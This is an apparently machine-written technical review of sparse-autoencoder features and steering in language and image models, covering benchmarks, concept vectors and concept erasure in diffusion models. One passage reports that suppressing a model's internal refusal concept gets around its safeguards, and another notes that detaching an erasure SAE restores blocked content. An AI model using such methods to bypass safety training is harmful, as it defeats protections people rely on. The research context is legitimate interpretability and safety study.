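SAE developers usually compare dictionaries by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. This is a poor guide to how useful the features are. Suppose one dictionary represents a text about dogs with two features, one for animals in general and one for what is specific to dogs. A second dictionary also has an animal feature, but its dog feature already includes "animal", so it needs only the dog feature for the same text. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, and the second is sparser. But the second dictionary's animal feature doesn't activate on text about dogs, so a user who turns it off to keep animals out of a story may still get a dog.

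Researchers call this feature absorption. *SAEBench* (2025) tests for it and for other properties that reconstruction error doesn't measure. These include whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, whether a language model can explain a feature, and whether removing features makes the model lose a particular piece of knowledge or a spurious correlation. A dictionary can do well on one test and badly on another, so developers have to choose the test that fits the intended use.

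AxBench can also miss damage caused by steering. It detects problems that show up in the response, such as broken grammar or an ignored instruction, but not whether a model steered towards baseball has become worse at arithmetic. Microsoft researchers reported this kind of damage in 2024, when they amplified a refusal feature in the small language model Phi-3 Mini. The model resisted more attempts to get around its safeguards, but its scores fell on several general benchmarks, even for harmless questions unrelated to refusal.

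Such damage is to be expected, because steering changes every token, even those unrelated to the concept. *Steering LLMs?* describes feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model and therefore less useful in production. Anthropic found that moderate steering left accuracy on medical questions roughly unchanged, which shows that the damage depends on the feature and on how strongly it is steered. Developers therefore have to measure the damage from each control on tasks it should not affect.

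### Concept vectors from Recursive Feature Machines

In February 2026, *Science* published a much more optimistic study. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, extracts concept vectors with Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs). Like difference-in-means, the method needs labelled examples, but it first trains a predictor of the concept, then finds the direction in the activations that the predictor depends on most.

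The examples come from general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts start with a prefix that calls up the concept, for instance by telling the model to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. The predictor $f$ learns to tell from an activation $h$ whether the prefix was there. It uses kernel ridge regression, which bases each prediction on how similar an activation is to the training examples. The method then computes the gradient of $f$ at each of the $N$ examples, which records how the prediction responds to each unit, and averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

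$$M=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

For two examples with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), the result is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The predictor is more sensitive to the left-hand unit, so the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction of greatest average sensitivity, is (1, 0). The method uses $M$ to adjust its similarity measure, retrains the predictor and repeats. According to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the steering vector is the top eigenvector of the best predictor's $M$, with its sign chosen so that higher values correspond to the concept. The researchers compute a vector for each layer and add it to the activations at nearly every layer.

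An RFM can ignore a difference between the two groups that doesn't help its predictions, whereas difference-in-means includes every difference in proportion to its size. But an RFM can still pick up an accidental property of the prefix if that property is a good predictor.

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples. The researchers steered 512 concepts in open models including Llama and DeepSeek. The concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place. The researchers found newer and larger models easier to steer, and the method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi.

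A follow-up shows how fragile these results can be. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, kept the RFM method but changed the token at which they recorded activations. Every prompt for Llama 3.1 8B ends with the same few formatting tokens, including one marker before the word "assistant" and one after it. The *Science* study used the marker after it. The table gives the share of concepts steered successfully:

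| Class | Marker before | Marker after | Chosen for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

In the rightmost column, the method picks the token that attends most to the prefix at each layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention to the prefix, because a prefix affects some prompts more than others. Telling a model to be afraid of snakes changes its answer to a question about its greatest fear much more than its answer to one about the colour of the sky. Together, the changes raised the success rate to about 95%.

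If the researchers had tried only the marker after "assistant", nine in ten fears would have looked impossible to steer. The choice of token also affected difference-in-means, so a low score on any steering benchmark may depend more on how researchers extracted a vector than on what the model represents. The same may be true of the simple vectors in AxBench, whose score halved from layer 20 to layer 31.

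The success rates in the 512-concept benchmark aren't comparable with AxBench scores. The judge there checks only whether the concept is present, and only the best output across several steering strengths counts. A response that ignored the question could pass, but it would score 0 on AxBench.

### When steering has beaten prompting

No steering method discussed here has matched prompting at getting an instruction-tuned model to include a named concept in its answers. On AxBench, supervised vectors, selected SAE features and better labels all narrowed the gap but did not close it.

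The 512 concepts don't overturn this result, because the researchers obtained the vectors for fears, moods and personas from activations that a prompt had produced. If the prefix hadn't evoked the fear of marriage, the predictor would have had nothing to learn. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to", but for these concepts the prompt could already produce the effect, which the vector can make stronger or easier to adjust.

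The claim is more convincing where asking doesn't help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so telling them to stop refusing often fails, but the *Science* study found that reducing the internal concept of refusal could get around the safeguards. Steering also improved performance on some narrow technical tasks, such as translating code from Python to C++, where asking for a correct translation doesn't make the model better at translating. The study reports improvements over standard prompting, though a more carefully written prompt might have achieved some of them.

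All of these results also required access to the model's activations, so the researchers could not test their method on closed commercial models such as Claude, whose users can change the prompt but not the activations.

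## SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion: sparse features in text-to-image models

Prompting usually steers a language model better than an SAE feature does. Features are more promising in image models, because users often want to change one part of a picture, and a prompt is a clumsy way to specify which part. The activations inside an image model form a grid that roughly matches the picture's layout, so a researcher can add a feature at only some positions.

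Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL that works in one to four denoising steps. They used its one-step mode, in which each part of the network runs only once per image, as in a GAN. Each feature therefore has a single activation at each position, and no later denoising step can amplify or undo an edit.

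### What each block adds

SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that bring in the text through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues ablated each in turn, looked at the resulting images and kept the four blocks that mattered most. Each block adds an update to the activation it receives:

$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij}=D^{\text{in}}_{ij}+\Delta D_{ij}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the position in the grid. The SAEs learned to reconstruct the update $\Delta D_{ij}$ instead of the output. Suppose an earlier block has already written "dog" at some position and the current block adds "fur". The output contains both, but the update contains only the fur, so features found in the update show what this particular block contributes.

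The grid has 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. From 1.5 million captions, the researchers collected 384 million updates per block. They trained one SAE with 5,120 features for each block and used it at every position. When the SAEs kept the ten strongest features at each position, they explained 59% to 74% of the variance, depending on the block.

To switch on a feature with decoder direction $\mathbf f$, they change the update to

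$$\Delta D'_{ij}=\Delta D_{ij}+A_{ij}\,\mathbf f$$

The grid $A$ holds the strength at each position. A user who wants tiger stripes on a pirate's face paints over the face, which sets $A_{ij}$ to a positive number there and to zero everywhere else. The edit adds the direction directly to the original update, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the picture. EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* links to a public demo with more than 20,000 features to try.

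### Four blocks with different effects

The ablations suggested that the blocks affect different aspects of the image. Ablating down.2.1 changed the sizes, orientations and framing of objects. The block up.0.1 seemed to add most of the colour and texture, and up.0.0 added local details. Ablating mid.0 had a subtle effect that the researchers found hard to describe. Users of the model already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block.

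For a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, some composition features matched the sloth, the tuxedo or the party decorations. Pushing down composition features removed strings of lights or tents from the scene. One style feature made its region bluer when pushed in one direction and more orange in the other. The edit strength multiplies the feature's own activation, so a strength of −1 would cancel the feature exactly. The researchers used −6, so the pictures show the effect of a strong push in the opposite direction rather than simple removal.

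Surkov and colleagues also measured how specific the features are. For each feature, they took ten images from the 5% that activated it most and computed how similar CLIP's encodings of them were. The table compares this with the same measure for neurons. The two columns on the right give the average colour change per pixel, out of a maximum of 765, when they pushed a feature to −10 times its activation. "Inside" means where the feature was strongly active and "outside" where it was inactive. (The published table's caption reverses these two labels, but the accompanying text makes the intended order clear.)

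| Block | Similarity, SAE features | Similarity, neurons | Change inside | Change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 (composition) | 0.76 | 0.65 | 148 | 116 |
| mid.0 (unclear) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 69 | 32 |
| up.0.0 (local detail) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 105 | 38 |
| up.0.1 (style) | 0.73 | 0.66 | 125 | 27 |

Random images scored 0.57 and images from the same prompt scored 0.89. Composition features fall about 60% of the way between these two scores, and neurons in that block about 25%. The change in colour shows how well an edit stays within its intended region. A style feature changes its own region almost five times as much as the rest of the image, but a composition feature changes the whole image, so painting a small mask for it may not keep the edit small.

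For the composition block, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote a caption for each feature. The researchers then ran SDXL Turbo on the 100 prompts closest to each caption. On average, a feature was active somewhere in 60% of the images from its caption's prompts, compared with 6% for random prompts. To test causation, they gave the model an empty prompt and switched on only that feature in the block. The resulting images had a CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the caption. Images that naturally activated the feature scored 0.21, and random images scored 0.12.

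What these features detect matches what they cause more closely than Arad and colleagues found in Gemma 2. GPT-4o never saw the images from the empty prompt, so it couldn't have fitted the captions to them. But the result covers only one block. The researchers found GPT-4o's captions unsatisfactory for the other blocks because the features' effects there were more subtle.

### Moving features from one picture to another

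To compare features with other ways of intervening, Surkov and colleagues built an editing benchmark called RIEBench. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same with "pig". The method

1. generates both pictures from the same starting noise,
2. uses a segmentation network to find the bunny and the pig,
3. ranks the features by how much more they contribute to the pig than to the bunny,
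4. generates the bunny picture again, adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features.

The method ranks features by their share of the total activation inside the pig's mask minus their share inside the bunny's. If a snout feature supplies 6 of 60 units inside the pig and 1 of 50 inside the bunny, its score is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. A long-ear feature that supplies none of the pig's activation and 5 of the bunny's 50 units scores −0.10, so the method subtracts it.

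The benchmark has 296 examples in nine categories, from 20 for changes of pose to 47 for changes of style. The researchers checked by hand that both pictures showed what they should and that the masks covered the right things. They then used CLIP to measure how well the edited picture matched the new prompt, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to measure how different it looked from the original. A good edit has a high CLIP score and a low LPIPS distance.

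One baseline moved neurons instead of SAE features. The other moved the blocks' entire updates, much like steering with a difference between two activations. For the same amount of visible change, edits made with SAE features matched the new prompt better than both baselines in every category except deleting objects. Deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture, possibly because the prompt for the edited image still includes them.

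The simple baseline was nevertheless highly effective. Moving more features at normal strength necessarily brought the result closer to that of moving the whole update, apart from the reconstruction error, because the features add up to the SAE's approximation of the update. The advantage of the SAE is that researchers can move only some of the features, and so only part of the difference. To do well on the benchmark, the SAEs kept 160 features at each position instead of ten, which leaves a person with far more to inspect.

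RIEBench also starts with a model that can already draw the pig. It tests whether the features capture the difference between two pictures, but not whether a user who has only the picture of the bunny could find the right feature.

Largely as expected, features from up.0.1 dominated edits of colour, material, background and style, and those from up.0.0 dominated the rest. The method rarely chose composition features, which surprised the researchers. The benchmark's design may explain this, since two pictures generated from the same noise and nearly the same prompt probably already have similar compositions.

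### The same features over more steps

Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs only on one-step activations, but the SAEs also explained much of the variance in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and throughout 20 steps of the original SDXL. The set of active features settled quickly and then changed little from one step to the next. Edits worked in both models without further training. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on Flux-schnell, a diffusion transformer, but showed only selected examples of its effects.

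SDXL needed one adjustment. At each step it runs the network twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{none}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{text}}-\epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

Suppose $w$ is 5 and a feature shifts an estimate by $\delta$. Adding the feature to both runs shifts the result by only $\delta$, because the difference between the runs stays the same. Adding it only to the run with the prompt shifts the result by $5\delta$, and also subtracting it from the other run shifts the result by $9\delta$. In one example, a tiger texture added to both runs stayed invisible even at double strength, while the other two methods worked. A researcher who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the feature had no effect.

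In the examples, edits that started at later steps preserved more of the original picture, and style features took effect later than composition features. A high explained variance shows that the same directions can rebuild activations from different steps, but not that a feature has the same effect at every step.

### Composition early, style in the middle

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps to look for changes over time. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and smaller model, and trained on the updates made by transformer blocks, as Surkov and colleagues did. With separate SAEs, they didn't have to assume that directions stay the same across steps, but feature 524 in one SAE has no particular connection with feature 524 in another. They therefore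 had to match features by their labels to follow a concept across steps.

They got these labels from 40,000 generated images. Vision models named and outlined the objects, and a feature received an object's name if its active area overlapped the outline with an IoU above 0.5. This threshold is far stricter than the 0.05 that Bau and colleagues accepted when comparing GANs. Each feature could match several objects, so the researchers averaged the objects' standard word vectors to get a single vector for each feature.

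Some features had no sensible label and were active only in one corner or along one edge, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the SAE uses them to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features for a picture. If so, these features come from the method rather than the image model.

The labels let the researchers predict where objects would end up. At each grid position, they compared the word vectors of the strongest features with the vector for a noun in the prompt, such as "palm". Positions with a close match formed the predicted outline. Outlines predicted from bottleneck features in the first pass through the network matched the final ones with an average IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's estimate of the finished image contained nothing recognisable at that point. The predictions had almost stopped improving by the middle step.

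The starting noise and the prompt determine the layout here, but the experiment shows that the network computes part of it in its first pass and that SAE features reveal this part. An IoU of 0.26 is still modest. The bottleneck has only 8 by 8 positions, which limits the precision, but a fixed blob in the middle of every picture would also score above zero.

Prediction alone doesn't show that features control the image, so Tinaz and colleagues also changed the features. To control composition, they tried to put an object in a chosen quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. To control style, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons or paintings, across the whole picture. They counted a style edit as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount.

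| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average gain in similarity | Visible change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

With four quarters, chance is 25%, so control over position works early but is mostly lost by the middle stage. When the researchers tried to add a book in the middle stage, a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book, but the large book elsewhere stayed where it was. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early ones rearranged the scene without giving it the style, and final ones changed only minor textures. The success rates for style overstate how well the edits worked, because an edit that changed the similarity at random would succeed about half the time.

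The comparison between stages isn't entirely fair. To move objects, Tinaz and colleagues set the edit strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. They needed the high early value because information can bypass the edited block through the U-Net's skip connections and the run without the prompt. A stronger edit might have moved more objects in the middle stage, though the edits there already distorted the image. For style, they chose the middle-stage features partly by looking at pictures and the features for the other stages by matching word vectors, so the early failures might partly reflect poorly chosen features.

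Even so, this order, with composition before style, agrees with earlier evidence from Prompt-to-Prompt. SDXL Turbo also seems to follow it, but across blocks instead of steps. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) also applied SAEs to several layers, steps and kinds of diffusion model in *Revelio*. They supported their interpretations by training small classifiers on the models' activations, which tests whether information can be detected there but not whether it can be used to control the output.

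### Concepts that a model leaves out

Developers can also use sparse features to find what a model fails to draw. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a large collection used to train image models, and had four models generate an image from each caption. They then used an SAE with 32,000 features to compare the real and generated images.

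This SAE doesn't read the generators' activations. It works on the output of DINOv2, a separate network that encodes finished images, so the method can test any generator whose images are available. To make the features less dependent on the random seed, the researchers required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real data points. For each feature $k$, they computed

$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(\text{mean activation on generated images}-\text{mean activation on real images}\big)$$

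where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A feature that is equally active on both sets scores 0.5. If its mean is 3 on real images and 0.5 on generated ones, the difference is −2.5 and the score is 0.08. The researchers called a concept suppressed if it scored below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scored above 0.9. These limits correspond to a difference of about 2.2 either way, so the number of blind spots depends on the scale of the activations.

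Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the plain white areas of documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wood textures in the background and dark shadows under animals. Some gaps were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky left out pans that the other three drew correctly. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 0.41 and 0.46 with those of the two unrelated models. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger errors.

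Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between the original and generated images come from vague captions rather than from the generator, such as a caption that fails to mention the bird feeder in a photograph. Some generated images matched the originals because the model had apparently memorised them, so a close match can also be misleading. The features belong to DINOv2, so turning one up does not change the generator. A developer who learns that a model avoids white backgrounds still has to fix this some other way, for example by changing the training data.

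### Images made to activate a feature

A label based on the pictures that activate a feature can miss what those pictures have in common. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) instead synthesises an image that activates the feature as strongly as possible. It adapts this idea from image classifiers to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using an SAE that other researchers had trained to remove concepts from the model's images.

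The method first finds up to three denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the 20 strongest. For each of these steps, it steers the model with the feature to get a starting image. It then adds the usual amount of noise for that step, runs the network and adjusts the image to increase the feature's activation. After 100 rounds, which take about a minute, it decodes the result. Penalties discourage fine-grained noise and keep the compressed image within the range the decoder can handle.

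One feature produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The pictures that activated it were all composed along the same diagonal but had no object or texture in common. A person looking only at those pictures could easily have missed this, and an object detector would have had no label for it. Another feature produced human figures at two of its three steps. By contrast, one of the model's original channels produced a jumble of eyes, paws, feathers and fur.

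Steering with the diagonal feature gave a fairly uniform pattern of grey-beige strokes, and steering with the figure feature gave mostly plain grey-blue images. The synthesised images help explain what these features detect, but the features aren't useful for controlling what the model generates.

This evidence is also only partly independent of steering, because the method produced only noise unless it started from a steered image. The result therefore depends partly on what steering the feature already produces. The strongest image for the diagonal feature raised its activation to 10.6, while normal images reach 3 or 4. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the settings and judged the results by eye, and they selected the features they present in detail. A better test would ask raters to match synthesised images to unseen pictures that activate the same feature.

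### Choosing the concepts in advance

All these dictionaries contain whatever features training happened to find, and *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the concepts users want are often missing. *CASL* addresses this by using supervision to align individual SAE features in a diffusion model with predefined concepts. It then shifts the model's activations along each aligned direction to see whether the concept changes. Its Editing Precision Ratio measures how specifically an edit changes the intended property and how well it preserves unrelated ones. This comes closer to testing control than the CLIP score that Tinaz and colleagues used for style.

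With supervision, the user knows which feature to adjust without searching through thousands or relying on an automatic caption. But someone has to name the concept first, and few people would have thought of diagonal composition or the white areas of documents. The labels can also introduce their own correlations, as they did for some supervised GAN directions. Because people chose the concepts, success is weaker evidence of how the model organises its activations.

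Supervision also removes one of the main reasons to use an SAE, since anyone with labelled examples can compute a difference-in-means vector instead. A supervised SAE therefore needs to have fewer side effects than that vector for the same change in the intended property.

A hybrid may avoid some of these losses. The concept-bottleneck method removes the least useful features from an ordinary SAE and adds a small supervised part for the concepts a user requests. Its reported gains are 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across vision-language models and image generation. Since the remaining features are unsupervised, a researcher could still find one that nobody had thought to name.

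## Erasing an object from generated images: detection without clean removal

Companies that run image generators may want them to stop drawing certain things, such as explicit or copyrighted material. Retraining a model on cleaned-up data is expensive, so researchers try to block the concept in the finished model. This is called concept erasure or unlearning. A harmless test case is to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from drawing horses while leaving everything else intact. Sparse features seem well suited to this because a developer could turn down a feature that is active only on horses.

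### How UnlearnCanvas scores erasure

UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark from 2024, covers 20 objects, including horses, bears and sandwiches, in 50 styles such as Cubism and watercolour. It supplies a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these objects and styles, and classifiers that name the object and style in a picture. Researchers erase one object at a time, generate pictures of all the objects in all the styles, and compute three percentages:

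- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures from horse prompts in which the classifier does not see a horse.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures of other objects that it still names correctly.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures whose style it still names correctly.

The headline score, the average of the three, can hide a lot of damage. A grey smudge counts as a successful erasure of a horse because it doesn't look like one. If erasing dogs also ruined every cat but left the other 18 objects perfect, in-domain retain accuracy would still be 18/19, or 94.7%.

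### Pushing horse features below zero

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained an SAE on activations from one cross-attention block of the U-Net, across all 50 denoising steps. They chose that block because ablating it damaged objects the most. Its activation is a 16 by 16 grid of positions, and the SAE describes each position with about 32 of its 20,480 features. To find the horse features, they ranked every feature at every step by its share of the total activation on horse pictures minus its share on other pictures. This score is much like the one that ranked pig features against bunny features in SDXL Turbo. On average, about two features per object scored high enough to use.

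At each position where a selected feature $i$ exceeds its average over all the pictures, SAeUron changes its strength $f_i$ to

$$f_i'=\gamma\,\mu_i(\text{horse})\,f_i$$

where $\mu_i(\text{horse})$ is the feature's average activation on horse pictures. The multiplier $\gamma$ is negative, and Cywiński and Deja used −20 for horses. The method then decodes the features and adds back the reconstruction error, as in the Sonnet experiments.

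Setting the feature to zero would be gentler, but other features may still represent the horse, and other blocks still receive the word "horse" from the prompt. A negative strength can compensate by pushing the activation away from horses.

In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) tried to concentrate each object in a single feature. They started with an ordinary SAE, assigned each object to its highest-scoring feature, and continued training with labels taken from the prompts. When the object was present, they added a penalty of $-\log\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is the feature's raw value and $\sigma$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. If the horse feature has $v=0$ on a horse picture, the penalty is 0.69, but at $v=3$ it drops to 0.05. Training therefore pushes the feature to be strongly active on horses.

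With one feature per object, developers need to try only 7 settings instead of 210. The average multiplier also shrank, from −21 in a re-run of SAeUron to −7, and the multiplier for horses shrank from −25 to −15. But the extra training discourages overlap only between objects and styles, not between different objects. Cats and dogs still shared a top feature at ten denoising steps, the same number as before.

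### Why strong pushes damage the picture

In June 2026, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues showed in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that when SAeUron or SAEmnesia is used to erase horses from generated images, a small multiplier leaves at least part of the horse and a large one produces severe artefacts. They attribute this to out-of-distribution activations.

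A small example shows how these arise. Suppose a layer has two units that stay between −6 and 6 in normal pictures. Grass gives the activation (2, −1), and the horse feature has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). At a position on the horse, where the feature has strength 5, the activation is

(2, −1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 3).

Setting the feature to zero would leave (2, −1), which is ordinary grass. Now suppose the feature's average on horse pictures is 0.5. With a multiplier of −20, its strength becomes −20 × 0.5 × 5 = −50, and the activation becomes

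(2, −1) − 50 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−28, −41).

This is about 50 from zero, up from 6. The later layers never received anything like it in training, so they may well draw a grey patch. A multiplier of −1 would give (0.5, −3), which is within the normal range but may not be enough to stop the rest of the network from drawing a horse.

To look for this effect in real models, Cassano and colleagues generated a picture of each object and recorded the activations wherever the SAE detected it. They then repeated this while steering with each method's median multiplier. They also used Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images as input, to flag pictures with large blobs, ghostly silhouettes or almost no content; the artefact rate is the share it flagged. Besides SAeUron and SAEmnesia, they tested G-SAE, a supervised design first used on language models, and the SDXL Turbo SAEs.

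| Method | Unit values outside the normal distribution | Vector lengths outside the normal distribution | Artefact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without erasure, the artefact rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% for SDXL Turbo. The true rates under steering may be higher than in the table. In a check of 150 pictures, 18 people flagged artefacts in 91% of those from SAEmnesia, while Qwen2-VL flagged them in 40%.

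The figures fit the explanation only loosely, since G-SAE had the lowest artefact rate even though nearly all of its vector lengths were abnormal. A more direct test would be to shrink the steered activations to a normal length without changing their direction, and check whether the artefacts disappear.

### Using the SAE only to find the horse

Cassano and colleagues propose patch replacement, which uses the SAE as a detector and leaves its decoder out. At each denoising step, the method

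1. runs the SAE's encoder at every position in the grid,
2. marks a position if any horse feature exceeds its average over a set of validation images,
3. also marks the neighbouring positions,
4. overwrites each marked activation with a copy of one from a random unmarked position in the same grid,
5. passes the grid on to the next layer.

If the marked area covers 60 of the 256 positions, the method replaces it with grass, sky or brushstrokes from the other 196. If the method marks every position, it uses random noise instead. It doesn't require anyone to choose a multiplier.

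Marking the neighbours matters because traces of the horse spread beyond the positions where its features are active. Without this step, unlearning accuracy with SAeUron's features fell from 85% to 49%. Copying from a random unmarked position erased objects more reliably than copying from the nearest one.

The table shows the results for erasing objects on UnlearnCanvas:

| Method | Unlearning | In-domain retain | Cross-domain retain | Average | Artefact rate |
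|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% | 57.0% |
| with replacement | 85.37% | 81.14% | 86.55% | 84.35% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% | 49.8% |
| with replacement | 91.37% | 91.92% | 97.97% | 93.45% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.14% | 96.14% | 95.56% | 89.94% | 43.1% |
| with replacement | 94.02% | 96.11% | 95.87% | 95.33% | 22.5% |

Cassano and colleagues report the best average, 95.33%, as a gain of 3.82 points over the previous best SAE method, SAEmnesia (91.51%). But SAEmnesia uses a different SAE as well as a different intervention. When the SAE is the same, replacement adds 1.9 to 5.4 points. SalUn, which adjusts selected weights of the image model and uses no SAE, scores 94.28%.

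Replacement reduces artefacts much more than it improves accuracy. In 1,183 comparisons between SAEmnesia's pictures with and without replacement, raters preferred replacement 75% of the time and the original method 4%, and called both pictures bad in another 20%. The benefit varied by object. With SAeUron's features, the artefact rate fell from 98% to 4% for birds but only from 57% to 53% for dogs, and it stayed at 31% for humans.

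Cassano and colleagues argue that replacement keeps activations in distribution because each copy comes from the model's own computation. This is true of each position on its own, but the arrangement may still be unusual, such as a patch of sky in the middle of a meadow. The accuracy scores are a weak test of the argument, because overwriting the marked positions with random noise gave almost the same average accuracy (89.9%) as copying activations in the same set-up (91.0%). An artefact rate for the noise would have been more informative, but they did not report one.

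On SDXL Turbo, replacement cut the artefact rate from 61% to 8%, but unlearning accuracy was only 14%, so the classifier still recognised the object in most pictures. The replacement took place in the block that mainly adds colour and texture, probably too late to remove an object.

### Features, multiplier or reconstruction

Cassano and colleagues conclude that sparse features are "not inherently suitable as control knobs". AxBench had also found a gap between detection and steering in language models. But bad erasures could come from the features themselves, from the steering strength, or from replacing the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

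Reconstruction is unlikely to be the main cause of the artefacts. In the tests of G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo SAEs, steering added a direction to the original activation without reconstructing it, and the artefact rates were still 43% and 61%. Reconstruction may add to the damage in SAeUron and SAEmnesia, though. SAeUron's object SAE leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, and Cassano and colleagues' steering formula for these two methods omits the step that adds it back.

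There is better evidence that the multiplier causes artefacts. They got worse as it grew, and SAEmnesia tried to reduce them in its example pictures by using a multiplier of −1 in only the last 25 steps. A small multiplier can also be enough to erase some concepts. Cywiński and Deja erased styles with one feature at each step and a multiplier of −1, and scored an average of 97.85%, compared with 83.69% for objects. They did not measure an artefact rate for either.

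Objects may need larger multipliers because their features are worse. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, work from May 2026, kept SAeUron's rule for suppressing features but changed how the SAE learns them. Their method, SAEParate, summarises the SAE's code for each picture as a vector $u$ of length 1, giving more weight to positions that attend to the object's name. For two pictures $i$ and $j$ of the same object, training adds the penalty

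$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the other pictures in the batch and $\tau$ is 0.07. Suppose a batch holds two horses with a similarity of 0.9 and a bear whose similarity to the horse $i$ is 0.8. The penalty is 0.21. If training lowers the bear's similarity to 0.1, the penalty is almost zero. The SAE therefore learns different codes for horses and bears, even if sharing features would reconstruct both more cheaply. Kim and colleagues also gave the encoder an extra layer so that it could separate the objects better.

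No two of the 20 objects shared any selected features. Erasing horses took three features and a multiplier of −0.75. Unlearning accuracy over all objects was 95.20%, and the three scores averaged 95.12%, nearly the same as the 95.33% for patch replacement. In a smaller controlled experiment, unlearning accuracy rose from 58% to 96% even though the unexplained variance also rose, from 17% to 22%. This is further evidence that reconstruction isn't the main problem.

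Comparisons between papers need some caution. Cassano and colleagues list SAeUron's average for objects as 82.29%, while the figures Kim and colleagues list for it average 89.96%. This 7.67-point gap is about twice the reported 3.82-point gain.

SAEParate's better-separated features made steering much more accurate, which counts against the word "inherently". But the results don't show that the erased pictures are clean, because Kim and colleagues used FID to judge the quality of the pictures that should stay intact and did not report an artefact rate for the erased ones. A multiplier of −0.75 doesn't guarantee a small push either, because the push also depends on how active the features are, which the new training changes. Running the artefact test on SAEParate and measuring its activation statistics would show whether separating the features also solves the problem of abnormal activations.

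Patch replacement works for erasing the horse because the rest of the picture already contains patches without one. It can't make the horse smaller or turn it into a zebra, so it is no substitute for an adjustable control.

### What "erased" means when the weights stay the same

None of these SAE methods changes the image model's weights. The SAEmnesia paper presents this as an advantage because detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the SAE attached, but anyone who downloads the model can remove the SAE and generate horses again.

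*Look But Don't Touch* describes erasure as ensuring that a model can no longer represent or generate a concept. By that standard, these methods do not erase the horse; they only keep it out of the finished picture. Patch replacement even depends on the model still representing the horse, because the SAE has to detect it in the activations at each step before the method can overwrite it.

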